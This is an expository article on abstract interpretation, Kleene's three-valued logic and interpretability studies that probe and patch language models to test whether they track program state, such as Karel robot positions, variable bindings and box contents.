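# Recovering abstract program semantics from trained neural networks for verification

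## What are abstract domains and three-valued logic, and what would it mean to find them in a network?

Program analysis works out what a program can do without running it on every possible input. Abstract domains and three-valued logic give it exact rules for calculating with incomplete information. An abstract domain is a collection of descriptions, such as "x is positive", each of which stands for a set of possible values. Three-valued logic adds "unknown" to true and false.

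A trained neural network is also a kind of program, though nobody wrote its instructions. Training adjusted its many numerical weights until its outputs were right. Researchers have begun to ask whether a network internally computes anything like the descriptions that program analysts use, whether a person could recover those descriptions, and whether they would help prove how the network behaves.

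Abstract domains come from abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. According to Miné's *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (2017), the aviation, car and space industries routinely use analysers built on this theory to check critical software.

### Concrete states and traces

Miné's first example is a short function that finds the remainder of A divided by B, where neither input is negative. It sets Q to 0 and R to A. While R is at least B, it subtracts B from R and adds 1 to Q. Then it returns R.

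A concrete state of this function consists of the current line number and the exact value of every variable. A trace is the sequence of concrete states that one run passes through. With A = 10 and B = 3, R takes the values 10, 7, 4 and 1 while Q counts from 0 to 3, and the function returns 1. The function's concrete semantics is the set of all its traces, one for each pair of inputs.

Suppose someone wants to know whether R can ever become negative. Running the function on every pair of integers would take forever, and the logician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of program behaviour for all programs. Static analysers instead cover every run in less detail, so they sometimes fail to prove something that is true. Analysts call this a false alarm.

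### The sign domain

The standard teaching example replaces each integer with its sign. *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2019) uses eight descriptions: <0, =0, >0, ≤0, ≠0, ≥0, "any sign" and "no value". "Any sign" stands for all the integers. "No value" stands for the empty set and applies to a line the program can never reach.

Two functions connect descriptions with sets of integers. Concretisation, written γ, maps a description to the set it stands for, so γ(≥0) is the set of all integers from zero up. Abstraction, written α, maps a set to the most precise description that covers it. For example, >0, ≥0 and "any sign" all cover the odd natural numbers, and α maps this set to >0 because it is the most precise of the three.

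The descriptions are also ordered by precision. One description lies below another, and is more precise, when its set is contained in the other's. The join of two descriptions is the lowest description that covers both, so the join of =0 and >0 is ≥0. Analysers need joins wherever two paths through a program meet. In the remainder function, Q is =0 when a run first reaches the loop and >0 when it returns to the top of the loop, so the join there is ≥0. Another pass through the loop leaves ≥0 unchanged, so the analyser can stop, and its result covers runs of any length.

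To carry a description through an operation, the analyser needs an abstract transformer, a rule that works on descriptions alone. (The name has nothing to do with the transformer architecture of modern language models.) Let F be the real operation and F# the abstract one. The transformer is sound if, for every description z,

F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)).

The left side is the set of results the real operation can produce from any state that z covers, and the right side is the set of everything the abstract answer covers. Soundness requires the right side to contain everything on the left, but it permits extras. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explains that applying sound transformers one after another through a program, or through the operations of a neural network, gives a description that covers every reachable state. A property that holds for everything the description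 covers therefore holds for every actual run.

It is easy to write an unsound rule for an abstract domain. Cousot recounts a sign analysis that Michel Sintzoff published in 1972, which used two descriptions, "pos" for zero and above and "neg" for below zero, and the familiar rule that pos times neg is neg. For 0 × −1, the rule gives neg, but the product is 0, which is pos. The rule is unsound because the true answer can lie outside the set it predicts. With these two descriptions, the only sound answer for pos times neg is "either".

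Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a transformer that always answers "any sign" is sound. A good transformer is also precise, meaning that it covers few states that cannot occur. For signs, the most precise sound transformer applies the real operation to everything in γ(z), then takes α of the results. Some domains have no most precise transformer. For example, the rational numbers whose square is below 2 have no tightest interval with rational endpoints, because one can always move the endpoints a little closer together. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* treats the design of transformers as a trade-off between precision and efficiency, with no single best choice in general.

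### How a sound analysis loses information

In the remainder function, R never goes below zero because the function subtracts B only when R ≥ B. The sign analysis cannot establish this. At the subtraction it has only R ≥ 0 and B ≥ 0, and the difference of two non-negative numbers can have any sign, so a better rule for subtraction would not help. The analysis needs the fact that R ≥ B, but a domain that stores one sign per variable cannot express a relation between two variables. Miné repeats the analysis with a domain of linear inequalities, which requires more computation but can express R ≥ B, and proves that the result lies between 0 and B.

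The same loss can occur with a single variable. The expression x − x is always zero, but when x is positive, the sign rule computes "positive minus positive" and returns "any sign" because it isn't told that both signs belong to the same number. Intervals, which record a lower and an upper bound, have the same problem. Miné (2024) gives an example in *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, where subtracting a variable between 0 and 1 from itself gives a result between −1 and 1.

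Cousot points out that the sign rule for multiplication is exact, meaning that the signs of the factors determine the sign of the product. But if y has "any sign", the rule gives "any sign" for y × y, even though a square is never negative and the domain includes ≥0. The result is sound but needlessly imprecise because the calculation doesn't use the fact that the two factors are equal.

Sintzoff's early analysis found the sign of a × a by treating positive and negative a as separate cases. If a is pos, the product is pos × pos, and if a is neg, it is neg × neg, so both cases give pos. Splitting into cases ensures that both occurrences of a have the same sign, but the number of cases can double with every variable split this way.

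### Kleene's three-valued logic

The logician Stephen Kleene introduced a three-valued logic in 1938. Its tables for "and", "or" and "not" are as follows.

| and | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | unknown | false |
| **unknown** | unknown | unknown | false |
| **false** | false | false | false |

| or | true | unknown | false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true |
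| **unknown** | true | unknown | unknown |
| **false** | true | unknown | false |

| p | not p |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| unknown | unknown |
| false | true |

With 1 for true, ½ for unknown and 0 for false, "and" is the minimum of the two values, "or" is the maximum, and "not p" is 1 − p. A definite value can override an unknown. "True or unknown" is true because it would be true whichever way the unknown turned out, and "false and unknown" is false for the same reason. This is a design choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* contrasts it with "weak Kleene" logic, where the third value stands for nonsense and any compound containing it is also nonsense, so "true or nonsense" is nonsense.

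Kleene's tables form a small abstract domain in which "true" stands for the set containing only true, "false" for the set containing only false, and "unknown" for the set containing both. Applying the ordinary two-valued operation to every combination of members and summarising the results gives the tables above. They are therefore sound, and each is the most precise sound table for its operation.

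They also lose information, as the sign rules do. If p is unknown, "not p" is unknown, so "p or not p" is "unknown or unknown", which is unknown. In ordinary logic, "p or not p" is true whatever p is. The output of the "or" table depends only on the two input values, not on the fact that one input is the negation of the other, so it allows for the impossible case in which both are false. More generally, if every variable is unknown, every formula built from those variables with "and", "or" and "not" is unknown, including every law of classical logic.

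When Kleene's tables give a definite result, every way of replacing the unknowns with true or false gives the same result. An unknown result may mean that the facts leave the matter open, or that the evaluation discarded a relation that would have settled it.

The same three-valued tables allow different readings of the middle value. Kleene used it for computations that never return an answer, and the philosopher Graham Priest later read it as "both true and false". Program analysts read it as "this description does not settle the matter".

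### How program analysts use the third value

Shape analysis examines what structures a program can build in memory, for instance whether a chain of linked cells might loop back on itself. The chain can have any length, so the analyser has to group cells together. *Parametric Shape Analysis via 3-Valued Logic* (Sagiv, Reps and Wilhelm, 2002) merges cells into one "summary node" when the program's variables do not distinguish them.

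In a list of four cells where the variable x points to the head, the head stays separate and the other three cells merge into a summary node. The link from the head to the summary node has the value ½, because the head links to the second cell but not to the third or fourth. The link from the summary node back to the head has a definite value of 0, because none of the three merged cells links to the head. The resulting two-node graph also represents every longer acyclic list.

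Sagiv and colleagues prove in their Embedding Theorem that a formula that evaluates to 1 on such a structure holds in every memory state the structure represents, and a formula that evaluates to 0 holds in none. If the value is ½, the formula may hold in all, some or none of those states. For example, the formula for whether the tail of the list contains a cycle evaluates to ½, because the merged structure represents some cyclic lists as well as the acyclic ones.

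An analysis can recover definite answers in two ways. First, the analyst can store the answer to an important question as an extra fact on each node. If the summary node is marked as not lying on a cycle, the structure covers only acyclic lists, even though evaluating the original formula on it would still give ½. The second way is a step called focus. When a variable moves from the head to the next cell, the plain rules say only that it *may* now point to some cell inside the summary node. Focus applies Sintzoff's case splitting to the memory graph, replacing this state with several more precise ones in which the unknown is either true or false.

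Model checking, which tests a model of a system against a property such as "every request eventually gets a reply", also uses the third value. Godefroid's 2013 summer school text, *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, describes abstract models with two kinds of step. A "may" step joins abstract state a to abstract state b if at least one concrete state in a can move to one in b. A "must" step requires that every concrete state in a can move to one in b. The claim "p holds after the next step, whatever happens" is true if p is true at the end of every may step, false if p is false at the end of some must step, and otherwise unknown.

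Traditional abstractions have only may steps. They can prove that a property holds on all paths, but an apparent violation might be on a path the real program cannot take. If an abstraction also has must steps, both proofs and refutations hold for the real program. The analyst builds an abstraction and checks the property, adding detail and checking again until the result is true or false rather than unknown.

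Before adding detail to the model, it helps to find out why the answer was unknown. Godefroid considers a program that sets x to 1 and then to f(x), where f is an arbitrary function, and asks whether x is always odd. The answer is correctly unknown because the model contains nothing about f. The unknown answer for "p or not p", however, is avoidable. A "thorough" evaluation removes it by considering every way of completing the model and answering true if the formula holds in all of them.

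Thorough evaluation takes more computation than quick evaluation. For propositional formulas, quick evaluation takes time linear in the length of the formula, while thorough evaluation is NP-complete, which means it has no known efficient general method. For linear temporal logic, a common language for properties of behaviour over time, the problem goes from PSPACE-complete to complete for doubly exponential time. Thorough evaluation is often unnecessary, because quick evaluation is already as precise if no proposition occurs both plain and negated once the negations are pushed inward. *Semantic Minimization of 3-Valued Propositional Formulae* (Reps, Loginov and Sagiv, 2002) gives an algorithm that rewrites a formula into one whose quick evaluation gives the most precise answers.

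### Hidden states, probes and activation patching

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each position, each layer produces a vector of numbers, or activations, called a hidden state. Its components are unlabeled, so we need a way to check whether it encodes, say, the sign of a variable.

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that takes hidden states as input and learns from labelled examples to predict a chosen property. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, stresses that this does not show that the network depends on the property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that the researcher has to choose the property in advance. This matters here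 because a probe for signs will not reveal that a network uses some other abstract domain that nobody has thought of.

Activation patching tests whether a model's output depends on particular activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then watching the output. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change in that context. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "interchange intervention", a term also used in the literature, as a synonym for activation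 patching.

### Two projects with one vocabulary

Two quite different lines of research speak of abstract interpretation and neural networks in the same breath.

In one use of abstract domains, the network is the program under analysis. An analyst describes a set of inputs in an abstract domain and pushes the description through the layers with sound abstract transformers. If the resulting description satisfies a property, so does the network's output for every input in the set. The domains are numerical, such as intervals or zonotopes (sets that also keep linear dependencies between variables). *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) traces this approach to AI², a 2018 analyser from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich. The abstract states are all part of the analyst's method, which would work equally well on a network with random weights, so a successful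 proof is not evidence that the network itself represents anything abstract.

In the other, the network itself supposedly does the abstract interpretation. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a language model on small programs that steer a robot around a grid. They then trained probes on the model's hidden states to predict the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. These three features leave out most of the grid, and Jin and Rinard describe the hidden states as encoding an abstract interpretation of the program.

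An abstract description can omit detail, record that a fact is unknown, or give a bound guaranteed to contain the real state. "Facing north" omits the rest of the grid but is definite, whereas "any sign" records that the sign is unknown. The labels in Jin and Rinard's experiment are always definite, because they come from executing each program on a known grid. But an abstract transformer given only the three labelled features would often have to return "unknown", because whether the robot faces an obstacle after a turn depends on parts of the grid that the features omit. A model that gets the obstacle right after a turn must be using more than the abstract state that the probe reads.

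To say in the full sense that a network computes in an abstract domain, one would need a decoding, a fixed map *d* from hidden states to descriptions. Let *h* be the hidden state before the network processes an instruction and *h′* the one after. The updates should then follow the abstract transformer for that instruction:

d(h′) = F#(d(h)).

The decoding should also be sound, meaning that γ(d(h)) contains every concrete state the program could be in at that point. If the decoding is sound at the start, the transformers are sound, and the update equation always holds, then by induction the decoding is sound at every later step.

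A probe supplies a candidate for *d*, but it cannot establish the update equation on its own, because a network might recompute each description from the whole preceding text without using the earlier one. Patching helps test whether the equation holds. If it does, replacing *h* with a hidden state that decodes to a different description should change what follows as F# predicts.

Soundness is the hardest property to obtain, because it must hold for every input, while a probe's accuracy is an average over inputs. A probe that is right 99 times in 100 is unsound, since in the remaining case the true state lies outside the description. Retraining the probe to answer "any sign" when its prediction is uncertain would reduce such errors, but those answers would then reflect the probe's training rather than the network's own representation. A hidden state that encoded "90 per cent likely to be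 positive" would represent a belief state, a distribution over the possibilities, rather than a set that must contain the truth.

To test whether a network uses an abstract domain, it is more informative to check for the domain's characteristic errors than to measure accuracy. A network that computes with signs and Kleene's three-valued logic, one operation at a time, should give "any sign" for y × y when the sign of y is unknown, and "unknown" for "p or not p" when p is unknown. If the decoded answers were "≥0" and "true" instead, the network would be tracking a relation between the operands that these domains cannot represent, and the sign rules and Kleene's tables would not correctly describe its updates.

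## Do language models trained on code compute an abstract state of the program?

Jin and Rinard tested whether a model trained only to predict text can learn what programs do. They used a robot-control language small enough that they could calculate the correct state after every instruction and compare it with what a probe reads from the model. Their probes recover much of the robot's state, but it is hard to say how much of that state the model computes and how much the probe computes. Researchers have since asked similar questions about larger models and richer programs, and found that some models answer correctly without keeping a running state.

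### A model that learns Karel

Karel is a teaching language from the 1970s in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used 8 × 8 grids with obstacles and markers, and five instructions. `move` takes the robot one space forward, or does nothing if an obstacle is in the way. `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it by 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on the robot's space. Karel also has loops and conditionals, but Jin and Rinard removed them, so every program is a plain list of instructions.

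Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text shows the five grids before and after the run, followed by the program, but never shows a grid partway through a run. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on these texts, then gave it new pairs of grids and had it write a program to turn each input grid into its output. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs did this correctly for all five pairs.

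The share of correct programs stayed around 10% for the first half of training, and at one point the model wrote the same program, nine `pickMarker` instructions, regardless of the grids it was given. Its programs then became more varied, though few were correct. The share rose from 25% to over 90% in the last quarter of training.

### Reading the robot's state

Jin and Rinard saved the model's hidden states at regular intervals during training as it wrote programs, and averaged them over the layers to get one vector per instruction. They ran the same programs to get the robot's actual states, then trained probes to predict the three features from the vectors: position, direction and obstacle. One probe was linear, and the other two were small neural networks with one and two layers. The scores below are geometric means of the accuracies on the three features, in per cent, at the end of the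 language model's training.

| Predictor | Current state | One instruction ahead | Two instructions ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One-layer probe | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer probe | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline: true current state, assumed not to change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Over the second half of training, these scores for the current state rose together with the share of correct programs (R² of 0.904, 0.886 and 0.821 for the linear, one-layer and two-layer probes). This correlation is only weak evidence that the model uses the states to write its programs, because any two quantities that climb steadily during training will correlate.

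Jin and Rinard argue from the right-hand columns that the model also encodes future states, because the baseline falls faster than the probes even though it starts with the true current state. But only the two-layer probe ever beats the baseline, by 1.7 points at two instructions ahead. The "current" state here is also the state after the instruction that the model is about to write. The hidden state determines that instruction, so it must contain some information about the next step.

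The two-layer probe's accuracy on early program states suggests that the model isn't simply recalling grids from its training data. Every training program has at least six instructions, so no output grid shows a state reached after one to five. The probe still gets the position right 93.3% of the time after one instruction and 74.9% after five. Accuracy falls to 62.9% after eight. Jin and Rinard point out that one would expect this decline if something were executing the program and making occasional mistakes, since the mistakes add up.

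### Does the model interpret the program, or does the probe?

A more serious objection is that the hidden states might contain only the input grids and a list of the instructions so far. Because it trains on thousands of correct answers, the probe itself could learn to execute those instructions. Jin and Rinard call this the "syntactic record" hypothesis.

The researchers tested whether the hidden states contain the robot's state or only a list of the instructions. They kept the hidden states fixed, changed what the instructions mean, recalculated every robot state under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict those states. If the hidden states contain only the list, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones. If they contain the robot's original state, the new probe has to compute the new state from it and should do worse.

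One invented language, "flip", swaps `turnLeft` and `turnRight`. In another, "adversarial", `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `pickMarker` and `turnLeft` turn it right, and `putMarker` and `move` turn it left.

Here is a short program worked by hand. The robot starts in column 3, row 3, facing north, and the only obstacle is in column 4, row 4. Row numbers increase upwards. The abstract position is the number of spaces east of the start, followed by the number of spaces north.

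| Instruction | Concrete state | Abstract state | Abstract state under flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | column 3, row 3, north; no markers | (0, 0), north, clear | (0, 0), north, clear |
| `turnRight` | column 3, row 3, east; no markers | (0, 0), east, clear | (0, 0), west, clear |
| `move` | column 4, row 3, east; no markers | (1, 0), east, clear | (−1, 0), west, clear |
| `putMarker` | column 4, row 3, east; one marker there | (1, 0), east, clear | (−1, 0), west, clear |
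| `turnLeft` | column 4, row 3, north; one marker there | (1, 0), north, blocked | (−1, 0), north, clear |
| `move` | column 4, row 3, north; one marker there | (1, 0), north, blocked | (−1, 1), north, clear |

The marker changes the concrete state but not the abstract one. For the first four instructions, the flipped robot's position and direction mirror the real robot's. The last `move` breaks the symmetry because the obstacle stops the real robot but not the flipped one. Under the adversarial meanings, the same program moves the robot one space north and then turns it on the spot four times.

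The new probes did score lower for the current state:

| Probe | Real Karel | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states hold more than a syntactic record. But the two-layer probe scores only 1.7 points lower on flipped Karel than on real Karel, compared with a drop of 5.9 points for the linear probe. They also blanked out the output grids and had the model read a given program. The drop then almost vanished, with the two-layer probe scoring 82.5 on real Karel and 82.4 on flipped Karel for the state after the instructions already read.

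They reply, correctly, that flip is a very demanding test, because a probe can usually get the flipped state by reflecting the real one. A small drop under flip therefore can't settle the question either way, and the argument rests mainly on the adversarial language. But four of the five instructions turn the robot in that language, compared with two in real Karel, where the marker instructions affect none of the three features. Even a probe working from a bare list of instructions would have more turns to track, so it might score lower. The scores for separate features are consistent with this. With the output grids blanked out, the linear probe lost 25 points on direction and under 4 on position after two instructions.

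A fixed difference in difficulty does not fully explain the gaps, because both were close to zero midway through training and widened later, as the model's programs improved. This link is strong for both invented languages with the linear probe, but with the two-layer probe, the adversarial gap for the current state does not correlate significantly with the share of correct programs. So the model's hidden states probably make the real meanings easier to extract than invented ones, but a strong probe can make up most of the difference by itself.

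### How much of this is abstract interpretation?

Jin and Rinard describe tracing the three features as "formally equivalent to performing an abstract interpretation". This is correct in the sense that a fixed abstraction function maps each concrete state to its description. But an abstract interpreter would have to work from the descriptions alone, without the grid from which Jin and Rinard took their labels.

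In the worked example, such an interpreter would start with the robot at (0, 0), facing north with nothing in front of it. After `turnRight` the obstacle feature would become "unknown", so after `move` the robot could be at (0, 0) or (1, 0). After `turnLeft` and another `move` there would be four possible positions, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). This set is sound because it includes the true position, (1, 0), whereas Jin and Rinard's probes can output only one position.

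Removing loops and conditionals also removed much of what makes abstract interpretation necessary. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives language models instructions for the full analysis, which must produce an interval for every variable at every point in a program. This analysis includes two steps that straight-line Karel doesn't need. It joins states where branches meet, and it "widens" the state at a loop, loosening the bounds so that the analysis can stop after finitely many passes.

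The probes are also unsound. After eight instructions, the two-layer probe gives the wrong position 37% of the time.

Nullability, the subject of dmodel's *how language models understand nullability*, comes closer to a real abstract value. A Python variable is nullable if it may hold `None`. This depends on all of the program's possible runs, so one run is not enough to label it. dmodel found that models develop an internal representation of nullability as they get larger and train for longer, and that they can track it within a local piece of code before they can track it across a whole program. The representation is sound only if a model never treats a variable as safe when some run could make it `None`, and dmodel's test set of 15 programs is far too small to establish that.

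### Do models update the state step by step?

Patching experiments on small models have found a few different methods for computing a program's state. Not all of them look like ordinary execution, which works out each state from the one before.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 37.8-million-parameter transformer on 17-line programs of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`. The model had to give the value of the variable on the last line, which could be up to four assignments away from a number. The programs also contained other chains of assignments as distractions. The model reached over 99.9% accuracy. To trace how, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed run into the original one. In many programs, the number moved along the chain from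 the 8 to the `b` in the next assignment, then to the `q`, and finally to the end of the last line.

Midway through training, the model had instead learned to answer with the number on the first or second line, which was right often enough to raise accuracy to 56%. The finished model kept some of that shortcut. When the answer was on the first line of a program with a longer chain, an early layer copied the number directly to the end of the question. For some programs, then, describing the model as simply following the chain would predict the right output but give the wrong mechanism.

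In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models that read a sequence of rearrangements of a few objects and have to give the objects' order after each one. They worked out what probing and patching should show for several possible algorithms, and found no evidence of the one that applies the rearrangements one at a time. Some models instead combined neighbouring rearrangements in each layer, so that after three layers a position held the net effect of the last eight. These hidden states encode how to get from one order to another. They don't encode the current order until the combined block reaches back to the start, so a probe for the current order would do poorly before then, even though the model had already done part of the computation.

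Other models first computed parity, which is whether the objects are an even or an odd number of swaps away from their original order. This ruled out half of the possible orders, and the models then worked out which of the rest was correct. Parity behaves like a small abstract domain, though Li and colleagues do not describe it that way. "Even" and "odd" each stand for a set of orders, and the parity of two rearrangements combined follows exactly from the parity of each. These models seem to calculate with an abstract description before reaching a concrete answer, which the Karel experiment did not establish.

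Large pretrained models can be less systematic when processing ordinary English. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved, and finally ask what one box contains. If a model tracked the contents of all the boxes as the text progressed, a probe on the last word before the answer should be able to recover every object's location. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text, where chance is about 12%. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%.

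Tang and colleagues then tested whether the model works through the changes to that one box in order, layer by layer. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers, but they were not. The model appears to gather the relevant pieces of text in parallel once it reaches the question. However, all these probes were linear. Jin and Rinard's two-layer probe scored 19 points higher than their linear one, so the model could still keep a running account in a nonlinear form.

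These models handle removal by attaching a kind of "removed" tag to the object's name, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box, not just the one mentioned in the text. This works on the original test set because no object there appears in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail if, for example, the hat is in Box 3 and the text includes an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. In such cases, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the object out of its answer 84% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. Erasing the tag from the hidden state restored the object to the answer in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

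Tang and colleagues found the tag with a three-way probe, whose classes are "does not exist", "exists" and "removed". "Removed" is a definite fact, so the classes are not a three-valued logic with an "unknown" value. But the result is a good example of how a recovered rule can be used. The model's rule for "remove" differs from the correct one, and the researchers knew from the difference which inputs to try.

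### What kinds of state can a transformer track?

Some kinds of state are harder to track than others, whatever method a model uses. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four levels, each including those above it in this table.

| Level | What the program does to a variable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Sets it once | `let x = 4` |
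| Aperiodic | Overwrites it with new constants | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` |
| Soluble | Updates it from its own old value | `x = x + 5` |
| General finite | Gives it the value of another variable | swap `x` and `y` |

The names come from algebra. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that any finite system of updates breaks down into a few types of simple component. A switch that can only change once is enough for the r-trivial level. The aperiodic level needs a register the program can overwrite, and the soluble level adds counters that return to zero after a prime number of steps. General finite problems can also contain components in which the order of updates matters in a way no combination of counters can reproduce, as in shuffling five objects.

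Tracking the robot's direction in Karel belongs to the soluble level, because `turnRight` adds one to a counter that returns to its starting value after four turns. In theory, a standard transformer with fixed numerical precision cannot track the direction through programs of arbitrary length. Such a transformer can solve all r-trivial problems and, depending on how it rounds, some aperiodic ones. An idealised transformer whose precision grows slowly with input length can solve exactly the soluble problems, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

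Jin and Rinard's results are consistent with the theorem because their programs have at most ten instructions. But the theorem limits what a probe can recover. If a probe could read the direction correctly from a fixed-precision transformer after any number of turns, adding the probe to the network as extra layers would produce a transformer that does what the theorem rules out. A recovered update rule for such a variable should therefore come with the maximum program length for which it holds.

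*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also tests models on the StateBench benchmark, with up to 64,000 assignments per problem. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, learned the r-trivial and aperiodic problems at those lengths but failed on much longer sequences. They didn't fully learn the general finite problems even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent architecture that updates a stored matrix at every token, handled the first three levels at all lengths.

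Among models with no special training for the task, two with 7 billion parameters got about 90% of the aperiodic problems right but did no better than chance on general finite ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well on r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but their accuracy on soluble and general finite ones dropped to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

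Ordinary code seems to include problems from both the hard levels and the easier ones. One indication is the number of steps in a run at which changing the variable's value could change the final output. This number is low for r-trivial and aperiodic problems and high for the others. In CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, this number is very low for many samples and very high for many others.

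### Variables in real Python

Probing is harder in real programs because the answer often appears in the text. Suppose a program contains the numbers 3, 7 and 12, and a variable ends up as 7. A probe that picks one of the three numbers at random will be right a third of the time without tracking the variable. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) therefore compares its probes with a guess among the values present in the program.

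They probed four code models for a variable's final value in real Python functions that they had executed. The probes scored about three times as high as a guess among all ten possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as high as a guess among the values present, and no model had a clear advantage. On the boxes task, their probes recovered an object's original location far more accurately (54% to 87%) than its later one (0% to 29%), consistent with Tang and colleagues' findings.

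Ravulapalli and Chadha's method can detect a tracked value under better conditions. In Python programs where the correct value did not appear in the text, probes on six models recovered it at 5.8 to 9.3 times the baseline, even when the model answered wrongly. The probes never did better than the model's own output scores, which often ranked the correct value second. Ravulapalli and Chadha were mainly interested in cases where the model answers wrongly, but some of their tests produced very few of those. Their negative results show how easily a probe can look successful on real code, but do not prove that the models hold no computed values.

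A probe may be able to read a value from a model's hidden state before the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave 16 models short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. At each layer they trained a linear probe to predict the answer. They also copied the hidden state into a run that contained the question but not the code, to test whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe succeeded an average of 10.7 layers earlier than the copying test, over a third of the network's depth.

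The model never became able to use some of the answers that the probe could find. When the number of nested function calls rose from one to three, the share of programs that the model resolved correctly fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, but the probe still found the answer at about the same layer. Chen and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat the layer where a probe first works as the place where the model "has" the state. Unlike Jin and Rinard, they looked only for the final answer, so their experiment doesn't show what the model stores about the intermediate steps.

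Developers can also train a model to follow execution by writing down the program's states. Code World Model, an openly available model from 2025, was trained on many recorded Python runs, and *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that it reliably predicts execution line by line. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) sets a similar task for much larger programs, in which the model predicts parts of the state at two checkpoints. Anyone can compare a written trace with a real run, which removes the doubt about what the probe contributes. But a trace gives only the concrete states for one input, not a description that covers many inputs, and it may not match how the model computes an answer when it doesn't write a trace.

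*Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) provides some direct evidence on whether code models rely on analysis that covers many runs. It trained models to produce call graphs, data-flow graphs and syntax trees, which are standard products of analysing code without running it. The models improved at simple analysis tasks but not at more complicated ones, and they got no better at writing, translating or summarising code. If they relied on this kind of analysis to write code, the training would probably have helped them write it. But the training may have taught them only a format for the answers, without changing their internal methods.

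Most of these experiments give the model everything it needs to work out the exact state, which real code often does not. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes branches that depend on random numbers, hidden settings or calls to outside services, and loops that a model skips because running them in full would take too long. In such cases the exact next state is not available, so the model has to track several possible states.

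## Can a network represent "unknown" as a third truth value?

A small network can learn Kleene's three-valued logic from examples. The evidence that language models trained on ordinary text represent "unknown" as a third truth value is weaker. Probes find a signal in these models that is distinct from both "true" and "false", but it could represent several things.

### A network trained on Kleene's logic

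In *THEIA*, Li (2026) trained a network with 2.75 million parameters on problems that mix arithmetic and logic. The network has to calculate a number c from a and b, compare c with a number d, check whether c belongs to a set S, and join the two results with a connective such as "and" or "or". For example, "3 + 4 ≥ 6 or 3 + 4 ∈ {2, 5, 11}" is true because 7 is at least 6. Li replaced each of a, b, d and S with an "unknown" symbol 15% of the time and labelled the problems using Kleene's tables. About 41% of the answers are "unknown".

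The network has four modules. The arithmetic module turns a and b into a vector of 128 numbers. The order and set modules each work on that vector, and the logic module combines their outputs. The network then compares the result with three learned vectors, for true, false and unknown, and answers with the closest match. The modules are ordinary small neural networks with no Kleene rules built in.

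Some combinations are so rare in the data that a network could get them wrong and still score well overall. "False or false", for instance, makes up less than 0.8% of the training problems. Li therefore tested all 39 entries of the truth tables separately, nine each for "and", "or", "implies" and "if and only if", and three for "not", with 10,000 problems per entry. In five training runs from different random starting points, the network's lowest score on any entry was 99.15%, on "false or false".

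Ordinary transformers can learn the tables too. With tuned training settings, a transformer with 3.64 million parameters passed all 39 tests in each of three runs, so the modular design isn't necessary.

The network also learns Kleene's characteristic errors from its labels. If a is unknown, Li's labelling rule makes c unknown, and then "c belongs to S" is unknown whatever S contains, even if S is empty and the statement must be false. Such needless unknowns would normally be a sign that a network uses Kleene's logic, but here they could simply reflect the labels.

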